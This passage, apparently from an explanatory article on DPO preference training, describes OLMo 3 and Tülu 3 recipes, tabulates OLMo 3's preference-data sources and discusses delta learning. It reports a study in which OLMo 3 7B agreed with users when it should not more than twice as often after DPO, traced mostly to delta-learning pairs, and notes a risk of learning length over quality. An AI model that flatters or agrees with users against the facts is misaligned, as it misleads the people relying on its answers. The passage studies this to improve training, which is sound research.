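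Finally, developers can inspect fixed data before training and trace problems back to it afterwards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open family of language models, agreed with users when it shouldn't more than twice as often after DPO as before. By training on parts of the preference data separately, the researchers found that pairs from one source caused more of this agreement than pairs from another. Such a test is much harder when the data depend on the policy at every step.

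### Fixed pairs in current recipes

The same study describes the training of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, another open model family. Both follow the three-stage sequence from the background section, with DPO as the preference stage. Documented recipes therefore still use fixed preference data, but in the middle stage. In the final stage, the model generates fresh responses and a program checks them.

OLMo 3's preference data contains about 260,000 pairs, which differ greatly from the textbook dataset.

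| Source | Number of pairs | How the preferred response is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Delta learning | 125,000 | It comes from the stronger of two models |
| GPT-judged pairs | 125,000 | A GPT model judges the responses |
| Conversations with several turns | 10,000 | Synthetic context or self-talk |

In the delta-learning pairs, Qwen3-32B generated every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B generated every rejected one. Neither is the model being trained, so the reference policy for DPO differs from both models that generated the data. The labels are based on the assumption that the larger model's response is better, and no one compares the two responses, so the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry process.

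*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a large difference in quality between the two responses in a pair was critical for improvement. For the GPT-judged pairs, its developers deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses. These pairs and the delta-learning pairs improved different abilities, and using both worked better than using either alone.

This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that greater contrast doesn't help unless one response comes from the SFT model. Their experiments used much smaller models and a different loss, so the benefit of contrast may depend on the setting. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) gives another reason for caution, concluding that generating all the pairs with one strong and one weak model underperforms. In five sets of results with this method, the average change over seven benchmarks ranged from −1.0% to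 +1.6%.

A large gap in overall quality makes it easy to tell which of two responses is better, but it doesn't show which of their many differences the model should learn, so the model may learn the wrong ones. In at least a fifth of OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs, the preferred response is at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, so a model could learn to write longer responses instead of better ones. When researchers trained on each source separately, the delta-learning pairs also produced more sycophantic agreement than the GPT-judged pairs.
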